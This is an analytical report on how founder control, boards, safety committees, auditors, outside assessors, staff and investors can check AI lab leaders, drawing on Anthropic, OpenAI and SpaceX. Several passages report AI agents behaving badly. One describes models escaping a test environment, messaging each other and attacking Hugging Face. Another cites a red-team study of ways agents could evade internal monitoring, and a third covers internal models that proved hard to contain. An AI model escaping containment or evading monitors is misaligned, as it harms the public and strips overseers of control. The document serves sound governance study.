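The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the group's model probably understates the effect slightly. The estimate is small because Anthropic continued its other research, and a lab can do much of the work for its next model while it waits.

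Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more. If the wait stayed in place the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. They used the same group's model, so their figure is not independent confirmation.

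These estimates measure how much the delay slows AI down, which was only part of its purpose. Six weeks of work on security could prevent a theft even if the delay barely changed when dangerous capabilities arrived. Whether it does depends on how Anthropic uses the time, which outsiders cannot yet judge.

The delay could also set Anthropic back far more than it slows the field. A lab three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose nearly half its lead by waiting six weeks while the rival carried on. Founders who can outvote their shareholders still cannot make other labs wait. Amodei's proposals reflect this limit. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he committed Anthropic to taking in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but said that limits on the pace of progress would need cooperation across the industry, with government support.

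#### Promises that Anthropic kept and dropped

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. There is at least one good example from February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude without restrictions, because it would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and told a court that the government's reaction had put billions of dollars of that year's revenue at risk. Private investors valued the company at $380 billion that month and $965 billion in late May. They were probably paying for its rapid growth, but the refusal clearly didn't deter them.

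The same month, Anthropic dropped a different commitment. Its 2023 safety policy had implied that it would pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, and the new version removed this. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make such promises alone if "competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI, a research centre, largely accepted that reasoning but warned that other companies had copied Anthropic's policy and might copy this change too. Anthropic was still private and had no quarterly results to defend. By Kaplan's account, the pressure came from rivals, and extra votes for the founders would not have relieved it. The commentary puts more weight on investors, who had just supplied $30 billion and expected growth.

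Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes does not. The anonymous commentator plausibly suggests that this depends on whether customers can see the decision. They can see a company refuse a contract and may trust it more afterwards, but they cannot see it decide against a risky training run, so they cannot reward that choice. If so, founder control would be most useful for decisions that nobody outside the lab hears about, but outsiders would have to trust that the founder was being cautious in those decisions.

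### Do founder-led companies do better?

Founder-led companies have often done well for their shareholders. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, found that large American companies run by their founders spent more on research and equipment than others. Between 1993 and 2002, an investor who put equal amounts into each founder-led company would have beaten the usual benchmarks by 8.3% a year. After allowing for differences in the companies, industries and chief executives, the advantage was 4.4% a year.

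That result supports having a founder as chief executive, but it does not show that founders need extra votes. Belén Villalonga and Raphael Amit (2006) separated these questions in *How Do Family Ownership, Control and Management Affect Firm Value?*, a study of Fortune 500 companies from 1994 to 2000. Family ownership added value when the founder was chief executive, or chaired the board with a hired chief executive. But dual-class shares and similar devices reduced the founder's advantage, and value fell when descendants took over as chief executive. A lab could therefore benefit from a founder's knowledge and ambition while keeping the power to replace the founder.

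Both studies measure value to shareholders, so they provide little evidence about harm to anyone else. A profitable founder-led lab could afford longer testing, but it could also build dangerous capabilities sooner. Fahlenbrach's finding about research spending is consistent with either outcome.

### Mission directors answer to nobody

Mission directors are another possible defence against investors at both Anthropic and OpenAI. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) think this defence is riskier than its supporters realise. They call these directors "agents without principals" because investors cannot replace them and no pay scheme can reward them for benefiting humanity, which is harder to measure than profit.

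Critics usually expect mission directors to do too little, since the company needs investors' money and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter add that the directors might do too much. In the worst case, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", the directors would hurt investors and set back their own mission.

Their precedent is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion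 to $26 billion in the following months, and that American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in the company.

The directors did not even get what they wanted, because in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the failed dismissal put investors' money at risk and many researchers who cared about safety later left.

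These are only two cases, and both have other explanations. Unilever's failed attempt to buy a consumer health business in January 2022 also hurt its shares, so the ice cream dispute cannot account for the whole loss. The OpenAI comparison depends on the directors having acted at least partly for safety reasons, which does not fit WilmerHale's findings. Fried also discloses that he has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

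Another reading of the Ben & Jerry's affair is that its directors had too little power. They controlled the social mission, but Unilever controlled operations and money, and used both to get around them. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues that this kind of two-level structure exposes a company's mission to an unchecked parent with other motives. On that view, labs should make their mission directors harder to bypass. Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement, but concede that what they call a "kill switch", the shareholders' power to abolish the trust, also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

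Fried told Gioino that he expects trustees who can lose their positions to back down if investors strongly object. That would protect investors but make the trust weakest when safety would cost them the most. Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether fully protected mission directors at OpenAI are good for society, and they accept that AI might threaten humanity. Losing shareholders billions of dollars would be a modest price for preventing a catastrophe, if the directors could recognise one coming.

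The complaint about accountability also applies to founders, since a founder with more than half the votes answers to nobody inside the company. Unlike mission directors, founders usually own enough shares to suffer from a bad commercial decision. But that gives them a reason to care about profit, which makes them more like the investors whom founder control is supposed to keep at a distance. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give most of their shares away. If they do, their incentives will be closer to a trustee's, and Fried and Reiter's objection will apply to them more strongly.

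### Who would hold the power instead?

Taking control away from founders would give it to someone else, and each of the obvious candidates has a serious drawback.

Without founder control, investors would have the votes by default, but some of them gain directly when a lab trains larger models. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud services and chips, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, and Amazon is one of its largest shareholders. Small investors, many of whom will own Anthropic through index funds they did not choose with AI in mind, are unlikely to vote on a training run. Investors could, however, dismiss a founder who had lost touch with reality, if they noticed before the damage showed up in the share price.

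Trustees have no profits to protect, but they depend on the company for information and might lack the expertise to question it. They can also be as stubborn as any founder.

Democratic governments answer to voters, and only a government can make every lab in a country slow down together. But governments can also act for the wrong reasons. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two most capable models, and Anthropic could comply quickly only by suspending both worldwide. The government called the security flaw behind the order very serious but classified its evidence. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed a technical account of the flaw, thought the model was working as intended. Months earlier, a judge had blocked other federal measures against Anthropic as probable retaliation for its dispute with the military.

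Amodei still thinks the government should be able to block dangerous releases, with a defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland sees huge problems with this but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. Altman is warier of giving governments such power, according to Wheatley. Davidson and colleagues give some reason for wariness. They list heads of state among the people who might misuse AI to take power, and a government that controlled the only leading lab would worry them more than several competing companies would.

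Unchecked founder control of an AI lab is, on balance, more dangerous than useful, though there is little evidence for either side. There is no known case in which a founder's votes saved a safety delay that investors were trying to stop, and no proven case in which they forced a dangerous model past a board that wanted to block it. The judgment therefore depends on which mistake would be worse. A founder who is too cautious costs investors money and makes patients wait longer for treatments that AI might have helped to find. Those are real losses, but a founder who is too bold could cause harm that nobody can repair.

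A lab might be able to keep most of the benefit without all of the danger by giving both the founder and an independent reviewer a veto over releases. The founder would keep enough votes to refuse investors who want a model released too soon, but could not release one over the reviewer's objections. In the earlier example, a reviewer who stopped three out of four disastrous releases would cut the 9.1% chance to 2.3%, the same as with the narrower spread. The reviewer could also wrongly block something valuable, and the protection would last only as long as the founder could not replace the reviewer.

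## Which checks inside a lab can hold against its founder?

Most of the checks labs have publicly described either depend on people the founder can replace or produce only advice the chief executive can ignore. The strongest exception is OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release and whose members Sam Altman cannot dismiss on his own. But there is no public evidence that it has ever stopped Altman from doing something he was determined to do.

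Four questions help in comparing the checks: whether the people who run a check learn the facts, whether they can stop a decision, who can remove them, and whether anyone has used the check against a chief executive who resisted.

### How OpenAI decides whether to release a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, sets out a five-step procedure for models that might cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks.

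1. Staff test the model and describe what it can do in a capabilities report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. A "High" model needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards.
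4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group sees the evidence but has no power to stop a release. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its chair and members to one-year terms and can decide without consulting them. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". A member who opposed a release that Altman wanted might not get another term.

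Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive details. That makes it harder to overrule the group without anyone noticing.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the original version, quotes a rule that the advisory group would send all its reports to management and the board at the same time. The 2025 version instead gives the committee "visibility into processes" and the power to demand reports, but directors must first suspect that there is something worth asking about.

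The commentary welcomed the board's right to reverse a decision because it gave directors an option other than firing the chief executive. OpenAI's directors could have used such an option in 2023. Reversing one release would have annoyed many employees but probably would not have led nearly all of them to threaten to leave.

### What the safety committee can do

The committee's powers are firmer than the framework suggests. OpenAI accepted them in writing in October 2025, when it needed California's attorney general not to object to its restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms:

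- The committee belongs to the nonprofit Foundation, not to the company.
- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- A contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- Its chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings.
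- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation must warn the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

The rule on directors goes further than the balancing the law normally requires at public benefit corporations. An OpenAI director who votes to hold back a dangerous model does not have to justify the lost revenue.

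Altman was a member of the committee when OpenAI set it up in May 2024. That September, OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said its remit covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots that harm people's mental health. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), thought the committee was meant to play a "pretty active role" under the deal.

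The memorandum does not specify who appoints or removes the committee's members. Boards normally choose their own committees, so the Foundation's directors could presumably replace them. Altman is one of those directors but has only one vote, so he could not remove Kolter without the support of most of the others, and most of them also sit on the company's board. The directors would have to notify the attorney general before weakening the committee's powers, but apparently not before replacing its members with more agreeable people.

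The committee's access to information is also limited. The memorandum guarantees its chair the information that the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety. If management kept a problem from the directors, the chair would not learn of it this way. The committee can demand more, but its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, found no public evidence that it has its own staff. The memorandum would support a request for staff, because it requires the company to provide the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs. The Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable.

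#### Has the committee ever overruled Altman?

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no pushback. The committee has used its power, but OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what Altman wanted. The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays management could easily accept. A long, expensive delay that Altman argued against would be much better evidence of the committee's independence.

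An incident in 2026 exposed a different limit. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".

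No public record shows whether anyone told the committee at the time. A power to halt releases would not have helped, because the attack happened during testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but the company has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could have stopped a test.

OpenAI had also just reported, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), that it had paused its staff's access to an unreleased model after failures during internal use that its pre-deployment tests had not caught. A committee that sees only the test results before a release would have missed those failures too.

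In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its Astra model and would slow its development, as the framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited Astra and the Hugging Face attack as evidence of growing risk, and Fortune (2026) reported a two-week pause in training. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that in September the company held back a version of Astra that "didn't quite meet the bar".

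These delays are good evidence that OpenAI's rules can affect its schedule. However, the public accounts do not establish who made each decision or whether Altman, the chief executive, disagreed, so the delays do not show that anyone overruled him.

Paul Christiano, who openly disagrees with much of the industry, has since joined the committee. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him in September, which also met California's demand for a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same requirement among Delaware's terms.

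Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Two months later he said of AI labs' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). A chief executive looking for a compliant committee would probably not want him on it. But OpenAI has not announced that it will stop this work, and one member cannot make it do so.

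### Release decisions at the other labs

Anthropic has published less about who could overrule its management. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, one of the seven co-founders, decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but did not need either's approval.

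Requiring two people to agree is better than leaving the decision to one, and Kaplan's share in the founders' votes gave him more standing than an ordinary employee. But two founders who have worked together for years may make the same mistake. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the prospectus for its public offering does not make clear who has the final say on a release, according to Stokel-Walker. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told him he had not seen "any explicit mandate" to defer to the board.

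The trust's directors could still pass a resolution against a release if they heard about it in time, and they could dismiss Amodei if he ignored it. But they would have to invent the procedure during the dispute.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework referred decisions about its most dangerous models to internal committees, such as the AGI Safety Council. Google has not explained what would protect a committee member who displeased senior management. Alphabet's management can overrule DeepMind's founder, but it might do so to speed up a release as easily as to delay one.

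Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework left it to a leadership team to approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. xAI's 2025 framework assigned particular risks to staff called risk owners. Staff at both companies can give advice, but neither document described a body that could overrule Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk.

### An independent chair

A board's chair usually sets its agenda, influences which papers the directors see, and can call them together without the chief executive. Musk chairs SpaceX's board and Zuckerberg chairs Meta's, so each has considerable control over the meetings where directors might question him.

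Appointing an outsider as chair would probably help the directors learn more, but the evidence for larger effects is thin. O'Reilly and colleagues found no significant effect on lawsuits in their small sample, and Nvidia's board brought Jensen Huang back even though it had a separate chair.

A chair normally has one vote, like any other director, and a controlling founder can remove a chair who causes trouble. The chair may also lack independence. In 2023, Brockman was both OpenAI's board chair and an executive under Altman, so the independent directors planned Altman's dismissal without telling Brockman. An independent chair might have insisted on a proper inquiry first.

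### An auditor who reports to the board

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes giving directors a source of information independent of management. Internal auditors are usually employees, but they report to the board and take no part in the work they examine. The head of audit tells directors how far they can trust the risk estimates they get from the chief risk officer.

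Schuett would have a lab's auditors examine whether its dangerous-capability tests are reliable, whether its security is adequate, and whether it follows its own safety framework. People who want to launch a model have a strong incentive to conclude that its safeguards are good enough, so the auditors would sit in on meetings and interview staff as well as reading reports.

An auditor could have checked the allegation that Altman misled Mira Murati about a safety procedure at OpenAI. Asking the company's lawyers and reading the records might have taken a day, and if the allegation was wrong, the check would have benefited Altman as much as anyone. But Schuett thinks it is hard to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed in 2023.

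Auditors could also look for unclear rules before a decision depends on them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three things auditors might examine: the models, the systems around them, and the company's decision-making. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date quickly, need scarce experts and can delay a launch. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay useful for longer, because committees and lines of authority change less often than models. They would cover who can override a safety rule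 and whether warnings reach the board, so they are the most relevant to executive dominance.

The frequency of audits also matters. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, three releases would come out between annual audits, so they also consider quarterly, rapid and continuous ones.

Auditors cannot stop a release. They can only report to the board, and at SpaceX or Meta the founder can replace the board's members. Schuett also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know enough about both auditing and AI. The proposal would help most at a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic, where directors already have the power to act but may not know when to.

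### Requiring a second person's approval

Armed forces require two people to launch a nuclear missile, and many banks require two signatures on a large payment. Labs use the same idea to guard against theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists approval by several people among the protections for unreleased weights.

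A lab could extend this rule to other actions that are hard to undo or easy to hide, such as switching off the monitoring of AI agents, sending weights outside the company, or training a model to obey one person. Software could block these actions until both people had approved. A founder could still order engineers to remove the restriction, but then more people would know about it.

The rule is much weaker if the founder can choose the second person. Suppose four managers are qualified to approve an action, and each has an independent 30% chance of agreeing to a dangerous order from the founder.

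- The rule names one manager who must approve: 30% chance that the order goes ahead
- The founder can ask all four until one agrees: 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

The second person also needs protection from dismissal and, preferably, direct access to the board. Even then, the rule only prevents actions, so it cannot make a founder hire more security staff or spend another month on testing.

### A successor who is ready

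A succession plan makes the threat of dismissal more believable, though it does not stop any decision. At both OpenAI and Nvidia, the people who wanted the old leader back could argue there was no good alternative.

A useful succession plan would name someone who had already agreed to take over in a dispute as well as if the chief executive fell ill. That person would need to know the board's reasons before the announcement and have some support among senior staff. The directors would need to write the plan themselves, since a founder who wants to be irreplaceable has little reason to prepare a rival. At SpaceX, a plan would help if Musk died or chose to leave, but it would not let the directors remove him.

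### Outside assessors who work inside the lab

Two labs recently let outsiders see much more of their work. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

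An inspection of this kind has already changed OpenAI's monitoring. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. METR's report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), described several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. It also found that when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

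That is a good result, but fixing a monitoring system is in a lab's own interest. The assessors have not yet had to publish something a chief executive badly wanted to keep quiet. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks, but those examiners represent a government agency that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish. The labs also invited the assessors in, and could presumably decline to renew the agreements.

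The main advantage of outside assessors is that the chief executive does not control their careers. An employee who calls a model dangerous may lose a promotion, but someone from METR who did the same would keep their job. Outside assessors' reports could also reach directors, regulators and investors without going through management. However, if OpenAI asked them to delay publishing a finding until after the model's release, it would arrive too late to prevent any harm. It therefore matters a great deal whether assessors can brief the safety committee in the meantime.

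### Staff as a check

Employees often know about a problem before any director or auditor does. A lab can easily replace one employee, but it would struggle to replace several hundred at once, especially while rivals are trying to hire the same people. That collective power helped bring Altman back in 2023, and employees can also use it against management.

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a promise not to build AI for weapons. Its founders held a majority of the shareholder votes at the time, so staff can influence a company even when its founders control it. But Google dropped the promise in 2025, and AI that replaces engineers would weaken this kind of pressure further.

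#### Exit terms

Staff can only act as a check if they can speak without risking heavy financial loss. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign and said he expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

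Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the clause, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. The signature does not prove that his denial was false, since people sign many documents without studying them. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Until then, the terms discouraged criticism from former employees, who otherwise had the least to fear from OpenAI's managers.

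#### Internal channels

OpenAI's framework lets any employee report a suspected violation, and the company promises to investigate. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to a director if the complaint was about that officer. Complaints about the chief executive need a similar separate route, because a hotline will handle them less well if it leads to a lawyer who reports to the chief executive. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could receive such reports, since auditors can go straight to the board and keep sensitive details inside the company.

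Even a warning that reaches the directors may harm the person who sends it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that the company had fired him partly because he sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. Whichever account is right, other employees could see that he had written to the board and then lost his job. Legal protection for whistleblowers may help, but it often takes effect only after their careers have been damaged.

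#### How shares can turn staff against a board

Labs pay many employees partly in shares, which gives them a financial reason to side with whoever keeps the share price up. For example, an employee who earns $400,000 a year and owns $4 million of shares has ten times their annual salary tied to that price.

- The board delays a release and the price falls 15%: the employee loses $600,000, or a year and a half's pay
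- The board dismisses a popular founder and the price falls 50%: the employee loses $2 million

A safer decision mostly benefits people outside the company, but it can lose employees money. They may reasonably resent that, particularly if the board has not explained its reasons. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. The directors owned no shares, so they were asking staff to accept a loss that they would not bear themselves.

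Shares also make it expensive to resign in protest. Employees typically earn a grant over about four years, so someone who quits after two gives up half of it. Regular chances to sell shares would reduce both problems, because employees who have already sold some lose less when the price falls and can more easily afford to leave. A lab could also pay its safety testers and auditors mostly in cash.

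Anthropic will have to watch for this conflict of interest because its staff may vote on whether the trust can replace one of the company's directors. If the trust wanted a new director in order to dismiss a chief executive whom investors liked, employees would be voting partly on the value of their own savings.

#### Employees' fears about unreleased models

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

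Using a model only internally would avoid some dangers to the public, but it would also bypass any check that applies only at release. The Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI had not released. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Six days after the report, Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay and paused the general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improved. The employees' worries may have influenced him, but because he chose to slow down, the episode does not show what they could have done if he had wanted to go ahead.

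## What can investors do when the founder has the votes?

Company law relies mainly on shareholders to discipline a chief executive, but a founder with most of the votes can ignore them. Investors have the most influence before they invest, while the founder still needs their money, and afterwards they can complain, sell their shares or sue.

### Before investing

An investor who dislikes a founder's extra votes can offer less for the shares. Adams and Ferreira review a study of companies that listed in the 1990s. Those with unequal voting rights sold for less relative to their earnings, and their shares later earned roughly normal returns, so the insiders had paid for their control once, through the lower price. Such a discount compensates the buyer but not the people whom a dangerous model might hurt.

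A large investor can do more through a contract, by asking for a board seat, for the results of safety tests, or to pay in stages that depend on an outside assessor's report. In 57% of the newly public companies that the law firm Freshfields surveyed, a private equity fund or similar owner kept the right to choose at least one member of the audit committee. An early investor could ask for the same right over a lab's safety committee.

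Delaware made such deals easier in 2024. Renta objects that the new law lets venture capital firms and other large early investors effectively control boards. Founders can use the law too. The ruling that prompted it concerned Moelis, an investment bank whose founder had a contractual right to approve most of the board's important decisions.

Whether investors get these terms depends on how badly the founder needs their money. Aggarwal, Eldar, Hochberg and Litov (2022) studied nearly 6,000 American listings and found that founders kept more control when private capital was plentiful. The leading labs have had plenty of willing investors. Contractual rights may also end when a company goes public, as they did for the Anthropic investors who used to elect one director.

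A listing is investors' last good chance to bargain, because removing the founder's extra votes later usually takes the founder's consent. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors check whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place if the lab missed a revenue target. They could ask a lab for an example of a launch it delayed when sales were already disappointing.

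Many investors accept unequal voting rights. Whitehead and Nash report that a record 36% of new American listings in the first half of 2026 had dual-class shares. Whether that is a record depends on which companies one counts, since Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, found dual-class shares at 37 of the 90 companies that listed in 2025, or 41%.

### What pension funds said about SpaceX and Anthropic

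In May 2026, before SpaceX listed, the heads of three large public pension systems in New York and California objected to its governance plans. In *Letter to SpaceX re*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026) called the reported arrangements the most favourable to management ever brought to American public markets at such a scale. They wanted one vote per share, or an end to the extra votes within seven years. They also asked SpaceX to appoint a mostly independent board, separate the jobs of chief executive and chair, and drop the rule that Elon Musk could not be removed without his own consent.

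The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large asset owners, followed with a letter that 16 of its members joined. According to Chief Investment Officer's *Council of Institutional Investors Warns of SpaceX Governance Risk*, the council accepted that founder-led companies can create a lot of value and said its concern was "accountability to shareholders". The Danish pension fund AkademikerPension refused to invest in SpaceX.

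SpaceX listed in June with both classes of shares. According to Whitehead and Nash, only Class B shareholders can remove Musk, and he holds about 91.6% of those shares. Despite the objections, SpaceX evidently found enough buyers to raise more than $85 billion, the largest offering on record.

Anthropic also faced criticism from SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds with ties to unions. The group asked Morgan Stanley, one of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the offering, and on November 10 it urged prospective investors to be cautious. Trading began nine days later. The group owned no SpaceX stock when it pressed regulators to scrutinise that company's disclosures, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Pressing banks and regulators has the advantage that the founder's votes don't count there.

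### Does founder control get worse with age?

Several studies suggest that any advantage dual-class companies have fades after a few years. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), reviewed by Adams and Ferreira, matched 563 dual-class companies with similar companies with one class of shares. They compared Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. At the end of their listing year, the dual-class companies averaged 3.20 and the others 2.81, a premium of 14%. After adjustment for other differences, the premium lasted about six years and became a discount from the seventh.

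The early premium appeared only at companies with relatively young founders in top jobs. The later discount was concentrated at companies where the gap between insiders' share of votes and share of equity had widened. On average, that gap grew from 15 to 23 percentage points over eight years as insiders' stakes shrank.

Anthropic's gap is already about 40 points, and it would reach 48 if the founders gave away the equity they have pledged. Donating shares is different from selling them, but both would leave the founders with less to lose from a commercial mistake.

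Kim and Michaely (2019) found a similar pattern in 920 dual-class companies. As the companies aged, their profit margins, productivity and innovation all deteriorated relative to other companies. Share prices rose by 4.4% when mature companies announced that they would give every share equal votes, but did not rise when young companies made the same announcement.

Evidence on investors' returns is more mixed. Ritter found that dual-class companies trailed the market by an average of 6.7 percentage points over their first three years, while other companies trailed it by 22 points. Dual-class technology companies beat the market by 13.8 points. But MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026), which covers 60 large listings between 2011 and 2021, reports that the typical company with unequal votes trailed the market by 22.4 points a year, compared with 16 points for those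 with equal votes.

Ritter and MSCI probably disagree partly because they summarise the results differently. Ritter uses averages, which a few enormous successes can raise, while MSCI uses medians, which those successes barely affect. MSCI also followed most of its companies for more than three years. Of the companies with full price data, 19 of the 24 with unequal voting rights fell more than 70% from their peak at some point, compared with 11 of the 22 others. The sample is small, but the results fit the earlier finding that powerful chief executives have more extreme results.

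Adams and Ferreira consider the evidence on company value inconclusive overall, because founders choose their share structures and companies with unequal votes also differ from others in other ways. The decline with age is more convincing than any general claim that dual-class shares are good or bad, because more than one study found it. None of these studies measured safety.

### Would a sunset clause help?

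The decline with age is the main argument for a time-based sunset clause. ISS-Corporate's *Dual Class Share Structures* says the Council of Institutional Investors accepts a limit of seven years or fewer, which is close to when Cremers and colleagues found that the premium disappears.

Few companies have agreed to a time limit on the founder's special votes. *Dual Class* (Jenkins, 2025) describes a survey of 259 American dual-class companies by the research firm Minerva Analytics. Nearly four-fifths had some kind of sunset clause, but only 24 had one with a time limit, and only six of those met the seven-year standard. Many of the other clauses end the special votes when the founder's stake falls below some level, so a founder can often keep control by not selling too much. Kim and Michaely suggest triggers that the founder can't manipulate, such as a maximum age or a regular vote by the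 other shareholders.

Seven years is also a long time for an AI lab. Anthropic began in 2021, so a seven-year clause starting at its 2026 listing would last longer than the company had existed by then. A lab could use a faster trigger tied to safety, for example by ending the founder's special votes if the founder released a model over the safety committee's objection. The founder would probably fight over the wording, but investors would not have to wait until 2033 to respond to a reckless decision.

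Ending founder control does not guarantee more caution. At Anthropic, the trust would still choose most of the directors. At SpaceX, power would pass to ordinary shareholders, who might want faster releases than Musk does. A sunset clause improves safety only if the people who gain power judge risks better than the founder did, or at least listen to someone who does.

### After the shares are listed

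Shareholders can still vote against a founder when they are sure to lose, and the result can show what the other shareholders think. Suppose a founder with 61% of the votes opposes a proposal to publish more safety test results, and it gets 30% of the total. That is more than three-quarters of the votes the founder doesn't hold.

- Votes held by other shareholders: 100% − 61% = 39%
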